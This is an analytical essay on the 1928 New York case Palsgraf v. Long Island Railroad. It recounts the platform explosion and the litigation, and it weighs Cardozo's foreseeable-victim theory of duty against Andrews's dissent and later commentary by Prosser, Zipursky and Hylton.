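# Palsgraf and whether the duty not to harm is owed only to foreseeable victims

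## The accident, the lawsuit and the law of negligence

The New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. Co.* (1928) is a leading decision in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue. Two railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel out of his hands, and the accident that followed hurt a woman standing elsewhere on the platform. Four of the court's seven judges held that she had no claim against the railroad, while the other three would have upheld the jury's award to her. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge and later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, wrote for the majority, and William Andrews wrote the dissent. Law teachers took up the case within a few years, and in 1990 the judge Richard Posner wrote that he believed it was the only case reprinted in every American casebook on torts. Lawyers still argue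 about it because the two opinions disagree about whether a careless act can wrong a person whom no reasonable observer would have thought it endangered.

### At East New York station

On 24 August 1924, a warm Sunday, Helen Palsgraf, a forty-year-old janitor and housekeeper, was taking her daughters Elizabeth and Lillian, aged fifteen and twelve, to Rockaway Beach. She had paid the fare and was waiting on the Long Island Railroad's platform at East New York station, in Brooklyn, when a train bound for another place pulled in. As it began to move off, two men ran for it. One got on without trouble. The other, carrying a parcel, jumped aboard but could not get his balance. A guard on the car, who had been holding the door, pulled him in, and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind. In helping him, they dislodged the parcel, which fell onto the rails and exploded.

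The package contained fireworks and was covered in newspaper. Cardozo (1928) wrote in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* that nothing in its appearance gave notice of what was inside. A tall coin-operated scale for weighing passengers stood further along the platform, and it toppled onto Palsgraf.

The New York Times reported the next day that the blast had injured thirteen people, and listed Palsgraf's injury as shock. None of the thirteen spent the night in hospital. Palsgraf was bruised, was treated at the scene and took a taxi home. She trembled for several days, then began to stammer. In mid-1926 she gave up work because of her health, and she was still stammering when the case came to trial. Nobody made much effort to find the man with the parcel, so in practice the railroad was the only party she could sue.

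### What a negligence claim had to show

Negligence is the civil wrong of injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must establish that the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care (a duty of care), that the defendant's conduct fell short of that standard (a breach), that the breach caused harm, and that the plaintiff suffered an injury for which the law gives compensation. Nobody can therefore collect damages from a driver who speeds through a crowd without hitting anyone.

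Without the guards' push there would have been no explosion that afternoon, but the same is true of the decision to run the train and the sale of the fireworks. Chains of causes extend back and forward without any natural end, so courts apply a further test, called proximate cause, to decide which consequences of a careless act a person is legally liable for.

The four elements do not specify to whom the defendant must have owed the duty. According to a 2017 book by Don Herzog, New York law in the 1920s required Palsgraf to show that the railroad had a duty of care and that a breach of it had injured her. She did not have to show whether the guards owed that duty to her, to the man they were helping or to passengers generally.

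New York's judges had not worked out a theory of proximate cause. Kaufman (1999), in *Benjamin Cardozo as Paradigmatic Tort Lawmaker*, describes courts that used two formulas and mixed them freely. The first, "natural and probable consequences", depended on what a person could foresee. The second, "natural and proximate" results, depended on how close the injury was to the careless act. A court's choice of formula did not predict who would win. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) the court held the seller of a mislabelled drug liable to a user who had never dealt with him. In *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866) the railroad carelessly set fire to its own woodshed, and the fire spread to a nearby house. The court refused to make the railroad pay for the house, although most people would expect a fire to spread.

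Cardozo had himself used both duty and proximate cause to decide negligence cases. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), he held that a car maker owed a duty of care to a man who had bought the car from a dealer, because injury to such a buyer was foreseeable. *Perry v. Rochester Lime Co.*, from the same year, is much closer to Palsgraf's case. A company had stored blasting caps on public land without a permit, and one night it left the storage chest open. Two boys stole a box, and the next day the caps exploded, killing both of them and an eight-year-old who had taken no part in the theft. Cardozo ruled against the eight-year-old's side on proximate cause, since the theft was a new and unexpected event. As Kaufman points out, he did not ask whether the company owed the boy any duty. Proximate cause was therefore an established ground on which a judge could have ruled against Palsgraf.

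### The trial and the two appeals

Palsgraf sued in October 1924 in the Supreme Court of New York, which despite its name is a trial court. The trial took place on 24 and 25 May 1927, before Justice Burt Jay Humphrey and an all-male jury. Her lawyer, Matthew Wood, called Palsgraf, her daughters and her doctor. He also called Herbert and Grace Gerhardt, a couple who had been at the station. Grace Gerhardt had seen the two employees help the running man but had not noticed the scale or Palsgraf. Her husband testified that the scale had been "blown right to pieces". A neurologist, Graeme Hammond, diagnosed traumatic hysteria. He thought the explosion was a plausible cause and expected the condition to last until the lawsuit ended.

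The railroad offered no evidence. William McNamara, a junior lawyer in its legal department, moved twice for dismissal, and Humphrey denied both motions. William Manz, who later reconstructed the facts of the case, suggested that neither side had spent much time preparing. Wood did not contact the Gerhardts until shortly before the trial, and Hammond first examined Palsgraf the day before it opened. Manz thought McNamara's entire strategy was to get the case dismissed. Posner called the railroad's case "a bargain-basement defense". The poor preparation mattered later because appellate judges work from the trial record. Nobody had established how far Palsgraf stood from the explosion, and the guards never testified.

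Humphrey told the jurors that the railroad was liable if its men "omitted to do the things which prudent and careful trainmen do" for the safety of people boarding and people waiting on the platform, and that failure injured Palsgraf. The jury was out for two hours and thirty-five minutes, including lunch, and awarded her $6,000. Statutory costs added $142.

The railroad appealed to the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate court. It argued that it could not have known the parcel was dangerous and had no obligation to search passengers' luggage. It also argued that helping a man catch a train was not negligent, and that any negligence was not the proximate cause of Palsgraf's injuries. In December 1927 the court upheld the verdict by three votes to two. Justice Albert Seeger, writing for the majority, thought the jury could reasonably have found it careless to help someone board a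 moving train. He saw no difference in principle between this case and the old squib case, in which a man threw a lighted firework, several people threw it on to save themselves, and the first thrower had to pay the person it finally injured. Seeger also relied on the high degree of care that a railroad owes its customers, but this part of his opinion was weaker because New York precedent did not extend that duty to station platforms.

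Presiding Justice Edward Lazansky dissented, joined by Justice J. Addison Young. Lazansky did not question the jury's finding that the guards had been negligent, but he argued that their negligence was not the proximate cause of the injury. The passenger had committed a separate negligent act by carrying a potentially explosive parcel into a crowded station, and this made the guards' negligence too remote a cause. Under Lazansky's reasoning, the railroad would have won without any court having to decide to whom the guards owed a duty of care.

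Because two justices had dissented, the railroad was entitled to take the case to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, which heard argument on 24 February 1928. The railroad's brief now stressed the emergency, arguing that once the man had flung himself at the train, the guards could either help him or "leave him to his fate". Wood replied that the jury had found negligence and that even the dissenting justices had accepted the finding. He also noted that the doors were still open as the train pulled out.

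On 29 May 1928 the court reversed by four votes to three and dismissed the complaint. Cardozo, joined by Judges Pound, Lehman and Kellogg, held that even if the guards had wronged the man with the parcel, they had not been negligent towards Palsgraf. He called proximate cause, on which Lazansky had rested his dissent, "foreign to the case before us". Andrews, joined by Judges Crane and O'Brien, argued in dissent that the guards owed a duty of care to everyone, and would have let the verdict stand. In *Palsgraf Revisited*, Prosser (1953) counted thirteen judges across all levels, seven of whom sided with Palsgraf at least in thinking that the matter was one for the jury.

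Palsgraf now owed the railroad $559.60 in costs, about a year's pay for her. Posner doubted that it ever collected.

### The opinions and the record

Cardozo's statement of the facts is the longest in any of the four appellate opinions, yet Posner called it "elliptical and slanted". It does not name Palsgraf or mention her daughters, her stammer or the size of the award. Cardozo described the parcel as small, about fifteen inches long, though witnesses had described it as large. Prosser complained that the court had ignored that Palsgraf was a passenger. This complaint is slightly unfair, since Cardozo's first sentence mentions her ticket, but he drew no legal consequence from it.

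In a 1976 book, John Noonan, a law professor who later became a judge, criticised Cardozo for deciding the case without regard to Palsgraf's circumstances and thought it unjust to charge her the costs. He also criticised legal scholars for leaving so many known facts unused, although a casebook had reprinted the trial record in the 1950s. Posner answered that judges swear to do equal justice to rich and poor, so Palsgraf's poverty gave them no principled ground for bending the rules. Posner seems right about the rule of liability, though his answer is a weaker justification for charging her the costs. Whether anyone could have expected a falling parcel to hurt her may depend on where she was standing, but not on her income or her children.

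The sources disagree about how far Palsgraf was from the explosion. Cardozo wrote that the scale stood "at the other end of the platform, many feet away". Andrews, in his dissent in the New York Court of Appeals, said that the record did not show her distance and guessed at 25 or 30 feet, "perhaps less". The New York Times had put the scale "more than ten feet away". Andrews was estimating the distance to Palsgraf and the other two the distance to the scale, but the scale fell on her, so the figures should be close. Posner found no support in the record for Cardozo's version. Cardozo may have drawn on the testimony of her daughter Lillian, who had gone to buy a paper at a newsstand "at the other end of the platform", and mistaken Lillian's position for her mother's.

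It is also uncertain what knocked the scale over. According to both opinions, the force of the explosion did, which fits Herbert Gerhardt's testimony. But people on the platform may instead have panicked and pushed it over as they fled. A stampede would have added a step between the guards' actions and the injury, which could matter to a judge concerned with proximate cause. The judges had no reason to look into it, however, because the railroad conceded in its brief that the explosion was the direct cause of Palsgraf's injuries.

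Wood asked the New York Court of Appeals to hear the case again. He argued that Cardozo had confused Palsgraf's position with Lillian's, and he objected to phrases such as "far away". The court refused on 9 October 1928, in a decision also called *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928). It reasoned in one sentence that even if Palsgraf had been nearer than the majority opinion suggested, she was not so near that anyone could reasonably have foreseen injury to her from a falling package "not known to contain explosives". The three dissenters agreed with the result.

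The majority's conclusion depended little on exactly how far Palsgraf stood from the parcel. If the parcel had been labeled "fireworks", a careful guard would have worried about everyone within reach of a blast, including someone thirty feet away. Because it was wrapped in plain newspaper, he had reason to worry only that it might break or land on somebody. A person right beside the train might have been in its way, but Palsgraf would have been as safe from a dropped parcel at ten feet as at thirty. Distance matters only in relation to a danger that someone can see, and the wrapping hid this one. Andrews did not dispute that the danger was hidden, and wrote that the guard "knew and could know nothing" of the contents.

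A better record would therefore probably not have made the judges agree. Andrews opened his dissent by saying that the result depended on one's theory of negligence. If negligence is the breach of a duty owed to a particular person or persons, Palsgraf had to show that the guards had breached a duty to her. If it is any act that unreasonably threatens the safety of others, whoever commits it is liable for all its proximate consequences, including an injury to someone most people would have thought was out of danger.

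## Cardozo's argument that negligence must wrong the person injured

Cardozo's opinion moves fast and relies heavily on quotation, and he did not number his steps, but his argument comes to this:

1. A person can sue only for a wrong to herself, and not for a wrong to somebody else.
2. A careless act wrongs her only if it breaches a duty of care owed to her.
3. That duty requires care only against dangers to her that a reasonable observer would have perceived before the act.
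4. Nothing about the parcel gave any sign of danger to Palsgraf.
5. The guards therefore breached no duty to her and did her no wrong.
6. Because they did her no wrong, the court had no reason to ask which consequences of a wrong the railroad must pay for, and proximate cause never came up.

Palsgraf's side had conceded step 4, and the last two steps follow from the others, so the argument depends on the first three.

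Cardozo supported step 1 by contrasting tort with crime. The state prosecutes a criminal for breaking the law, but a person who brings a tort claim, he wrote, "sues for breach of a duty owing to himself". Palsgraf also could not take over the parcel owner's complaint, as an insurer who has paid a claim takes over its customer's right to sue. He added that medieval law had no general claim for negligence. An injured person sued in trespass, which required direct and personal aggression, and claims for indirect harm grew out of trespass later. Cardozo concluded that "affront to personality" was still the keynote of the wrong.

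He also accused Palsgraf's side of treating "wrongful" and "a wrong" as the same thing. An act can be "wrongful" because it is antisocial without being "a wrong" to anyone in particular. A man who drives recklessly through a crowded street acts wrongfully towards other travellers, but only because anyone can see that he might hit them. Driving at the same speed on a race course would not be wrongful. Cardozo drew step 3 from this, in the best-known sentence of the opinion: "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed".

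Cardozo required that a defendant be able to foresee danger to the person injured, but not how the accident would happen. Someone who releases a force he knows is destructive can be liable even if it takes an unexpected path, and someone who fires a gun should foresee danger to almost anyone within range. If the guards had known about the fireworks, the railroad could not have escaped liability by pointing out that nobody expects a weighing machine to fall on a passenger.

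### The bundle, the valise and the bomb

Cardozo tested his principle on four imagined accidents. One abridged text of the New York Court of Appeals opinions, of a kind common on the web, leaves out three of them and his remarks on intended harm. These omissions make his conclusion seem more abrupt than it was.

In his opinion for the New York Court of Appeals, Cardozo imagined a guard stumbling over what looks like a bundle of newspapers on the platform but is really a can of dynamite. Anyone may kick waste paper, so the guard has not been careless, and Cardozo expected readers to agree that a passenger injured at the far end of the platform has no claim. He then supposed that the guard stumbles instead over a valise left by a porter. The guard may owe the valise's owner some care, but Cardozo asked why that should help the distant passenger, whose claim to bodily safety is "neither greater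 nor less" because the guard has wronged someone else.

This comparison is probably the best argument in the opinion. The danger to the passenger is the same in both cases, and it seems odd that his compensation should depend on who owned the luggage. But the guard's conduct also differs, since he was careless when he stumbled over the valise but not when he kicked the waste paper. A critic can say that the passenger should recover in the valise case because somebody has to bear the loss, and a careless person has less ground for complaint than an innocent one. Cardozo would answer that the guard was careless only about luggage. That answer assumes step 3, so the comparison makes the step attractive but doesn't prove it.

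He then imagined someone who jostles a neighbour in a crowd and knocks a bomb to the ground. Cardozo wrote that the jostler does not violate the rights of people at the edge of the crowd, and that the wrongdoer as to them is the man carrying the bomb. The example matters because someone might object to the valise on the ground that the guards at East New York had, at most, endangered a man's property, and damage to a parcel may seem too trivial to support a claim for bodily injury. Cardozo agreed that this difference between the property at risk and the injury Palsgraf suffered made her case look worse, but said that the result would be the same without it. It also follows that Palsgraf's real complaint was against the passenger with the fireworks, but this was of little use to her because nobody had found him.

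In Cardozo's last example, the guard throws the parcel down on purpose. Even then he does not appear to threaten Palsgraf's safety, and Cardozo reasoned that the railroad could hardly be more liable to her for an accident than for a deliberate act. This argument will not persuade anyone who already disagrees with him. Someone who thinks the careless push made the railroad liable will be even more confident that the deliberate throw would, because deliberately smashing a passenger's property is worse than dropping it.

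### Harm meant for someone else

In *Talmage v. Smith*, a Michigan case that Cardozo cited, a man threw a stick at one boy and hit another, and the court allowed the injured boy to recover. Lawyers call this doctrine transferred intent, because the law treats the intent to hurt one person as if it were aimed at the person hit. The doctrine looks like a counterexample to Cardozo's argument, since the injured boy seems to recover for a wrong aimed at someone else.

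Cardozo wrote that people sometimes act at their own peril, meaning that they must pay for the harm they do even if they could not have foreseen it. Lawyers now call this strict liability. In one sentence, he suggested that certain cases of transferred intent might fall under it. He then put those cases aside and defined a wrong by what is natural or probable, "at least when unintentional".

Cardozo usually would not have needed the exception. A reasonable observer would see that throwing a stick at one member of a group endangers the others, so they are foreseeable victims whom step 3 already protects. The difficulty is a victim nobody could have expected, such as a man asleep behind a hedge. As courts usually state the doctrine, liability does not depend on whether the thrower could have known he was there. If the sleeper can sue, then on Cardozo's principles either he is collecting for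 a wrong to the intended target, which contradicts step 1, or he was wronged by a danger that nobody could see, which contradicts step 3.

Treating the case as one of strict liability does not really remove the difficulty. A man who carefully throws a stick for his dog and hits the same sleeper would ordinarily owe him nothing. The sleeper is in the same position in both cases, and the attacker is liable only because he meant to hit someone. The sleeper's claim therefore depends on the attacker's fault towards another person, and Cardozo had said that a wrong to another person could not help a plaintiff.

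Transferred intent shows that a legal system can give an injured person a claim of his own even when the defendant's fault lies in how he treated somebody else. Cardozo limited his definition to unintentional harm, and one can reasonably reply on his behalf that the law treats deliberate attacks more harshly, so its rule for them implies nothing about carelessness. But a court could coherently hold that each of us owes every other person a duty not to injure him by attacking anyone, or by being careless towards anyone. Cardozo's limit on negligence is therefore a choice among possible rules, and it needs a reason beyond the meaning of the word "wrong".

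### How much a wronged person can recover

Cardozo had decided that the guards did not wrong Palsgraf, so he did not need to say how much a railroad owes to someone it does wrong. He was willing to assume, "without deciding", that someone negligent towards the plaintiff would be liable for every consequence, "however novel or extraordinary". He cited several authorities, including *Polemis*, a 1921 English decision. Workers unloading a ship had dropped a plank into the hold, which ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The court made their employers pay for the whole ship, although nobody could have expected a fire. Zipursky (2012), in *Palsgraf, Punitive Damages, and Preemption*, writes that Cardozo cited *Polemis* approvingly and argued that proximate cause would have been no obstacle if the railroad had been liable at all. That is somewhat too strong, because Cardozo expressly left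 the point undecided.

Cardozo also cited *Smith v. London & South Western Railway*, in which a fire that began beside the track crossed a field and burned a cottage. Goodhart (1930), in *The Unforeseeable Consequences of a Negligent Act*, called it the leading English case on such consequences and found *Palsgraf* in direct conflict with what the English judges had said, even though Cardozo had cited them. This is probably because their remarks covered two questions that Cardozo wanted to keep separate. He could accept that a person who has been wronged may recover for surprising harm, but not that a person outside the visible danger has been wronged at all.

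Keeping these apart has an awkward result. Suppose a woman had been standing right beside the train, where a falling parcel might have hurt her foot, and the explosion burned her. The guards had reason to take care for her, so on Cardozo's assumption the railroad might have to pay for all her burns. Palsgraf would get nothing for injuries from the same explosion, which was no easier to foresee in one case than in the other, because she had not also faced a small risk of a bruised foot.

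Cardozo may have noticed the problem, because he added a reservation. He wrote that the law might have to distinguish between kinds of interest, so that conduct threatening only slight damage to property would not automatically lead to liability for an unforeseeable bodily injury. Under that distinction, the guards' carelessness with the man's parcel might not entitle him to recover for burns. The distinction would not affect the woman beside the train, since the foreseeable danger to her was bodily injury. Cardozo said that other distinctions might be necessary but did not elaborate.

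### Prosser's charge

William Prosser, from whose textbook generations of American lawyers learned tort law, criticized both Cardozo and Andrews for asserting their premises instead of arguing for them. He was equally critical of the commentators, writing in *Palsgraf Revisited* that they had "galloped off in all directions".

Prosser distrusted arguments of this kind because he regarded "duty" as a label that judges attach to decisions they have already made on policy grounds (Goldberg and Zipursky, *The Moral of MacPherson*, 1998). A duty exists, he wrote, "if the court says there is a duty". If he was right, Cardozo's argument has the order backwards, because a court first decides whether railroads should pay for accidents like this one, and only then announces whether the guards breached a duty to the victim.

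The charge is unfair as applied to step 1, since Cardozo gave at least some argument for it, but it is a serious objection to step 3. He supported step 3 in three ways, none of which is enough to establish it.

Cardozo's example of the speeding driver shows that an act is careless because of the danger it creates, but not that the act can wrong only the people it foreseeably endangers. People can agree that speeding on an empty race course is harmless and still disagree about whether speeding in a crowded street wrongs a victim the driver could not have foreseen.

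Cardozo also objected that the opposite view would demand impossible foresight. Before anyone could accept such a standard, he wrote, "Life will have to be made over, and human nature transformed". The objection works well for the guard who kicks what looks like waste paper, since he could avoid liability only by treating all litter as a possible bomb. It works less well for a guard who has already been careless. The guards could have avoided liability to Palsgraf without guessing what was in the parcel, by handling the man and his parcel with the reasonable care the law already required.

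Cardozo's remaining support is the history of trespass, which backs the idea that a plaintiff must complain of something done to her. It gives little support to the idea that she must have been a foreseeable victim, because by his own account earlier law made people act at their peril "much oftener" than the law of his day.

Goldberg and Zipursky reject Prosser's general scepticism about duty. They argue that scholars who share it have trouble explaining basic limits on liability for negligence, including the limits on any duty to rescue a stranger or to protect people from purely economic loss, and must either call these limits anomalies or invent a separate policy for each. They also note that many constitutional scholars once dismissed "rights" in the same way and that most have since stopped. These are good reasons to take duties seriously, but they do not show how far the duty of care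 extends. A judge could accept them and still think that the guards breached a duty owed to Palsgraf.

### Zipursky on who can sue

Zipursky, a law professor at Fordham University, tries to supply the justification that Prosser found missing. He is puzzled that Cardozo ruled against Palsgraf because he thinks Cardozo did not want to contest any of the four elements of a negligence claim. A railroad obviously owes care to people waiting in its stations, and Cardozo said that Palsgraf was entitled to protection from unreasonable hazards. Cardozo was also willing to assume that the guards had been careless in some way. Palsgraf had been hurt, and Cardozo put causation aside.

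According to Zipursky, Palsgraf lost because the duty and the breach in a negligence claim must concern the same person. Her lawyer relied on a duty to Palsgraf but, to show a breach, pointed to the guards' treatment of the man with the parcel.

Many lawyers remember *Palsgraf* as a decision that the railroad owed Palsgraf no duty at all. Zipursky blames Prosser's textbook for part of the confusion. Against the no-duty reading, he cites a sentence that Cardozo borrowed from a Maryland judge, which requires a duty to the plaintiff "the observance of which would have averted or avoided the injury". On his reading, the railroad did owe Palsgraf a duty, but the scale would have fallen on her even if the guards had observed that duty. Zipursky remarks that scholars have written as if they never read the words about averting the injury, which come just after a page break in one of the standard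 printed reports.

This reading relies on a distinction between two kinds of duty. The duty not to litter is owed to nobody in particular, but an attack is always an attack on someone, and a person who throws a grenade into an occupied house wrongs everyone inside. Philosophers call the duty not to attack a directed duty, meaning that it is owed to a particular person and that breaching it wrongs that person. Zipursky thinks the duty of care is directed too, so that strictly speaking we have many separate duties of care, one to each person our carelessness might injure.

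Zipursky then asks why the law should let anyone sue at all. He starts from the premise that each of us is entitled to be free of other people's demands when they are backed by the force of the state. A lawsuit is such a demand, so it needs a special justification, which is that the defendant has wronged the plaintiff. Because the state forbids the plaintiff to take revenge, it should give her some other way to respond. Zipursky calls this civil recourse, and he calls the resulting rule, that only the person wronged can sue, "substantive standing". The rule excludes the view that an injured plaintiff is a kind of volunteer prosecutor, whom the law pays to punish carelessness on the public's behalf.

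This is a strong defence of step 1. It explains why a passer-by who witnesses reckless driving cannot sue, however badly the driver behaved. Zipursky adds that where someone can collect for a wrong to another person, as when a family sues over a death, a statute, a contract or a rule of equity has had to create that right.

Zipursky relies on Cardozo's remark about affront to personality for step 3, which limits the duty to visible danger. If the guards had ignored a danger to Palsgraf, they would have failed to take her seriously as a person, but merely causing her injury was not such a failure. Her right was only against bodily injury caused by someone's failure to take care not to injure her.

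This appealing idea gives step 3 more support than anything else Cardozo wrote, but liability for negligence does not depend on the defendant's attitude. A driver who fails to see a pedestrian because he is thinking about lunch has no contempt for the pedestrian, yet he is liable because he did not take the care he owed. "Affront" must therefore mean something like a failure to take the care owed to a person, so we cannot tell whether the guards affronted Palsgraf without already knowing what care they owed her. Whether there is a better moral argument is a question for philosophers of directed duty.

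### Hylton on judges and juries

Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, doubts that Cardozo held any such theory. Hylton, who analyses tort law through economics, thinks Zipursky's distinction between having no duty and breaching no duty is merely verbal, because Palsgraf loses either way. Whether the question is if the railroad owed her a duty or if it breached one, Cardozo's answer depends on whether anyone could have foreseen injury to her. Hylton would stop referring to duty and say that liability depends on foreseeability.

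Hylton thinks *Palsgraf* is "obviously" a case about proximate cause, though Cardozo said otherwise. Proximate cause usually depends on foreseeability and is usually decided by juries. By presenting the same issue as one of duty, Cardozo gave it to judges. Hylton calls this a "power play" and thinks its purpose was to make the law more predictable. The disagreement in the lower courts had just shown the need for predictability. Some courts might have objected if Cardozo had admitted that he was taking the issue away from juries, so it was safer to say that proximate cause had never been involved.

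Hylton also warns against treating Cardozo as a consistent theorist. In *Goodman* (1927), Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the United States Supreme Court, laid down a firm rule that drivers who did not stop, look and listen at railroad crossings would lose their claims. In *Pakora* (1934), Cardozo, by then a member of the same court, rejected the rule, pointing out that following it could endanger a driver, and preferred to leave such questions to juries. Hylton finds this hard to reconcile with *Palsgraf*, where, on his reading, Cardozo wanted the same kind of firm rule as Holmes.

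This is partly persuasive, since *Pakora* is a good reason not to build a whole philosophy of tort law on one of Cardozo's opinions. But the power play has several problems as an explanation of why he wrote what he did. Cardozo said that foreseeable danger is sometimes a question for the court and sometimes, "if varying inferences are possible", for the jury, and he decided it himself because Palsgraf's side had conceded that the parcel looked harmless. He also did not need the language of duty to keep a case from a jury. He had ruled on proximate cause himself in the blasting-cap case twelve years before, and Hylton accepts that existing precedents on proximate cause would probably have justified a ruling for the railroad. Hylton also admits that he has no empirical evidence that the law became more predictable afterwards.

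Hylton's position is also in some tension with itself. If it makes no difference whether we speak of duty or breach, it is hard to see how Cardozo could have shifted power by choosing one word over the other. In American courts, judges generally decide whether a duty exists and juries generally decide whether a defendant breached it, so the label affects the division of power between judge and jury that Hylton thinks Cardozo cared about.

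His proposal to speak only of foreseeability also leaves out whose harm must be foreseeable. Perhaps anyone could have foreseen damage to the parcel. Cardozo and Andrews disagreed about whether that was enough, or whether harm to Palsgraf had to be foreseeable.

One of Hylton's examples helps to show that the rule that a person can sue only for a wrong to herself is separate from foreseeability. He imagines a gunman who sprays a dance hall with bullets and, by luck, hits only one of the hundred people there. All hundred were foreseeable victims, and Hylton agrees that the gunman breached his duty to each of them. Yet the injured man cannot collect compensation on behalf of the other ninety-nine, because he can sue only for the wrong to himself. Zipursky is therefore right that the rule limits claims independently of foreseeability, and Hylton is right that it cannot decide Palsgraf's case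 without some further premise about foreseeable danger.

### The premise a critic must deny

In his New York Court of Appeals dissent, Andrews accepted most of Cardozo's argument, including steps 1, 2 and 4. He agreed that Palsgraf could not rely on somebody else's claim, and described hers as one for "a breach of duty to herself". He wrote that negligence involves a relationship between a man and "those whom he does in fact injure". He also agreed that nobody could have known what was in the parcel.

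He had to deny step 3, the claim that an act can breach the duty owed to a person only if a reasonable observer, before the act, would have seen a danger to that person. A critic can deny it without claiming that the guards should have foreseen an explosion, by holding that people who create an unreasonable danger to anyone thereby breach a duty to whomever they injure.

A critic could instead reject step 1 and treat tort suits as a way for the public to discourage carelessness. Zipursky believes many modern scholars see them roughly this way. But rejecting step 1 gives up much more than Palsgraf needed to. It also requires another explanation of why damages go to the injured person and not, say, the first witness to file a claim. Rejecting step 3 avoids that difficulty, but it removes Cardozo's limit on how many people can sue, and another limit has to replace it.

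## Andrews's argument that care is owed to everyone

In his dissent, Andrews argued that anyone whose act unreasonably threatens the safety of others is negligent, no matter who is hurt, and breaches a duty owed "to the world at large". In his view, anyone the act injures can sue if the negligence was the proximate cause of the injury. He relied on that requirement to keep careless people from being liable for every consequence of their acts.

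Andrews's duty to the world is narrower than it sounds. Little (2007), in *Palsgraf Revisited (Again)*, points out that Andrews might well have used Cardozo's test to decide whether the guards owed care to anyone at all. They would have owed it only if their act put somebody in foreseeable danger. A guard who kicks what looks like waste paper puts nobody in foreseeable danger, so Andrews could have excused him as readily as Cardozo did.

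Little treats Palsgraf's claim on this view as derived from the duty to the passenger with the parcel, but Andrews called her claim "original and primary", words Cardozo had used in his own opinion. The danger to the passenger or his parcel explains why the push was careless, but Palsgraf's complaint is that the careless push injured her.

Andrews also accepted that some injured people have no claim, however careless the defendant was. A trespasser cannot demand that a landowner make the land safe. If a railroad must fence its tracks to keep out cattle, a man who wanders onto the line cannot complain that the fence is missing. The fence is an awkward example for Andrews, because the railroad has broken a duty and a man is hurt as a result, yet he still loses because the duty was not for his benefit. Cardozo could likewise say that the duty to handle parcels carefully was not for Palsgraf's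 benefit. Andrews would presumably answer that a fencing requirement has one particular purpose, while due care protects society in general. But whether due care protects society in general is the point in dispute, and he needed his other examples to establish it.

### Speeding drivers, widowers and insurers

Andrews wrote that a driver who speeds down Broadway is negligent whether he hits an approaching car or misses it by an inch. He thought such driving wrongs everyone who might have been there. Ordinary speech supports him, since we call the driver negligent without asking towards whom. But anyone who might have been on Broadway is also a foreseeable victim of a speeding driver, so Cardozo could use nearly the same example to support the opposite conclusion.

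Andrews next pointed out that New York judges often discussed proximate cause in cases where, he said, the discussion would be "wholly irrelevant" if Cardozo's theory were right. He cited *Perry*, Cardozo's own decision about the stolen blasting caps. This is a good debating point, but children near an open chest of explosives are foreseeable victims, so Cardozo could have thought the company owed the dead boy care and still have had to consider proximate cause.

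Andrews thought several kinds of claim showed that the law already compensated people outside the immediate danger. Children could recover for the negligent killing of their father, and a husband for the loss of his injured wife's services. An insurer that had paid for a fire could collect from the person who carelessly started it. Lawyers said that the insurer was suing in its customer's right, but Andrews called this a "cloud of words" that hid the fact that the fire had injured the company too.

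However, a father's carelessness could defeat his children's claim, and a customer's carelessness could defeat the insurer's. We would expect this if the claims of children and insurers derived from someone else's, but it is odd if they have claims of their own. Andrews replied that in such cases the defendant's negligence is not the proximate cause of the loss. This seems strained, because a speeding driver contributes to a man's death in much the same way whether or not the man looked before crossing. Children and insurers also suffer because of what happened to someone else, whereas the scale fell on Palsgraf herself, so her case would be no weaker if all their claims were derivative.

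*Polemis*, the case of the plank and the burned ship, was closer. One of the English judges had said that dropping the plank was negligent because it might injure "workman or cargo or ship". Andrews took this to mean that danger to any of them was enough to make the employers pay for the ship, and he thought that was the law "as it should be and as it is". But a falling plank obviously threatens the ship it falls into, so the shipowner was a foreseeable victim even though the fire was unforeseeable. The decision therefore does not settle whether a duty is owed to an unforeseeable victim.

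Andrews's best illustration was a hypothetical he took from an unpublished manuscript by a torts scholar whom he did not name. A chauffeur carelessly runs into another car, not knowing that it is full of dynamite. The explosion kills A on the pavement nearby. Flying glass cuts B, who is sitting at a window across the street, and C, who is at a window a block away. Ten blocks away, the noise startles a nursemaid, and she drops a baby.

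On a theory like Cardozo's, A can recover, B's claim is a question for the court or jury, and C and the baby lose because the chauffeur had no reason to think that a collision endangered them. Andrews agreed that the baby should lose and left C's claim open, but he rejected this reason. He argued that C was entitled to sit safely in his office and the baby was entitled to use the pavement. If they cannot recover, it is because the chauffeur's negligence was not the proximate cause of their injuries.

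The example is persuasive because the same carelessness and the same explosion injured both B and C. It seems strange to say that the chauffeur wronged a man across the street but not a man a block away. But any limit on liability will treat some people in similar positions differently, and Andrews still had to say where to draw his own.

### From the push to the scale

Andrews did not expect philosophy to help courts decide how far to trace the effects of an act. A boy who throws a stone into a pond, he wrote, changes its history "to all eternity". He compared causation to a river. Near a junction we can still tell the brown water of one tributary from the clay-stained water of another, but further down they mix completely. A court can likewise follow the effects of an act for some distance before it can no longer separate them from the effects of everything else.

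Andrews offered what he called "hints" for judging that distance. The negligence must at least be what lawyers call a but-for cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it. If a builder lays bad foundations for a dam and the dam breaks for some other reason, he is not liable for the flood. Palsgraf's case easily meets this requirement, because she would not have been hurt without the push.

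A court should also look for a natural and continuous sequence. Here one event followed another without a gap, from the falling parcel to the falling scale. Andrews also asked whether the negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. He concluded that it was, because the railroad had conceded that the explosion was the direct cause. But that concession left open how much of the explosion to attribute to the guards' push and how much to the hidden fireworks.

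Too many intervening causes can break the connection between negligence and injury. Andrews counted only one, which was that the blast knocked a scale onto Palsgraf instead of throwing her to the ground directly. He did not count the passenger's decision to bring fireworks into a station, which Lazansky had relied on in the court below. The omission is defensible because the fireworks were already in the parcel when the guards pushed, so nothing new came between the push and the explosion.

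Remoteness in time and space matters because it makes other causes more likely to intervene. An overturned lantern sets fire to a shed fairly directly, but whether the fire then crosses a city depends on the wind, the width of the streets and the buildings in between. Palsgraf's injury followed almost at once, and Andrews estimated that she was no more than thirty feet away.

Andrews also asked whether a prudent person could have foreseen the result. He thought that, given such an explosion, injury to someone as near as Palsgraf was "most probable", although nobody could have said whether glass, wreckage or a falling machine would cause it.

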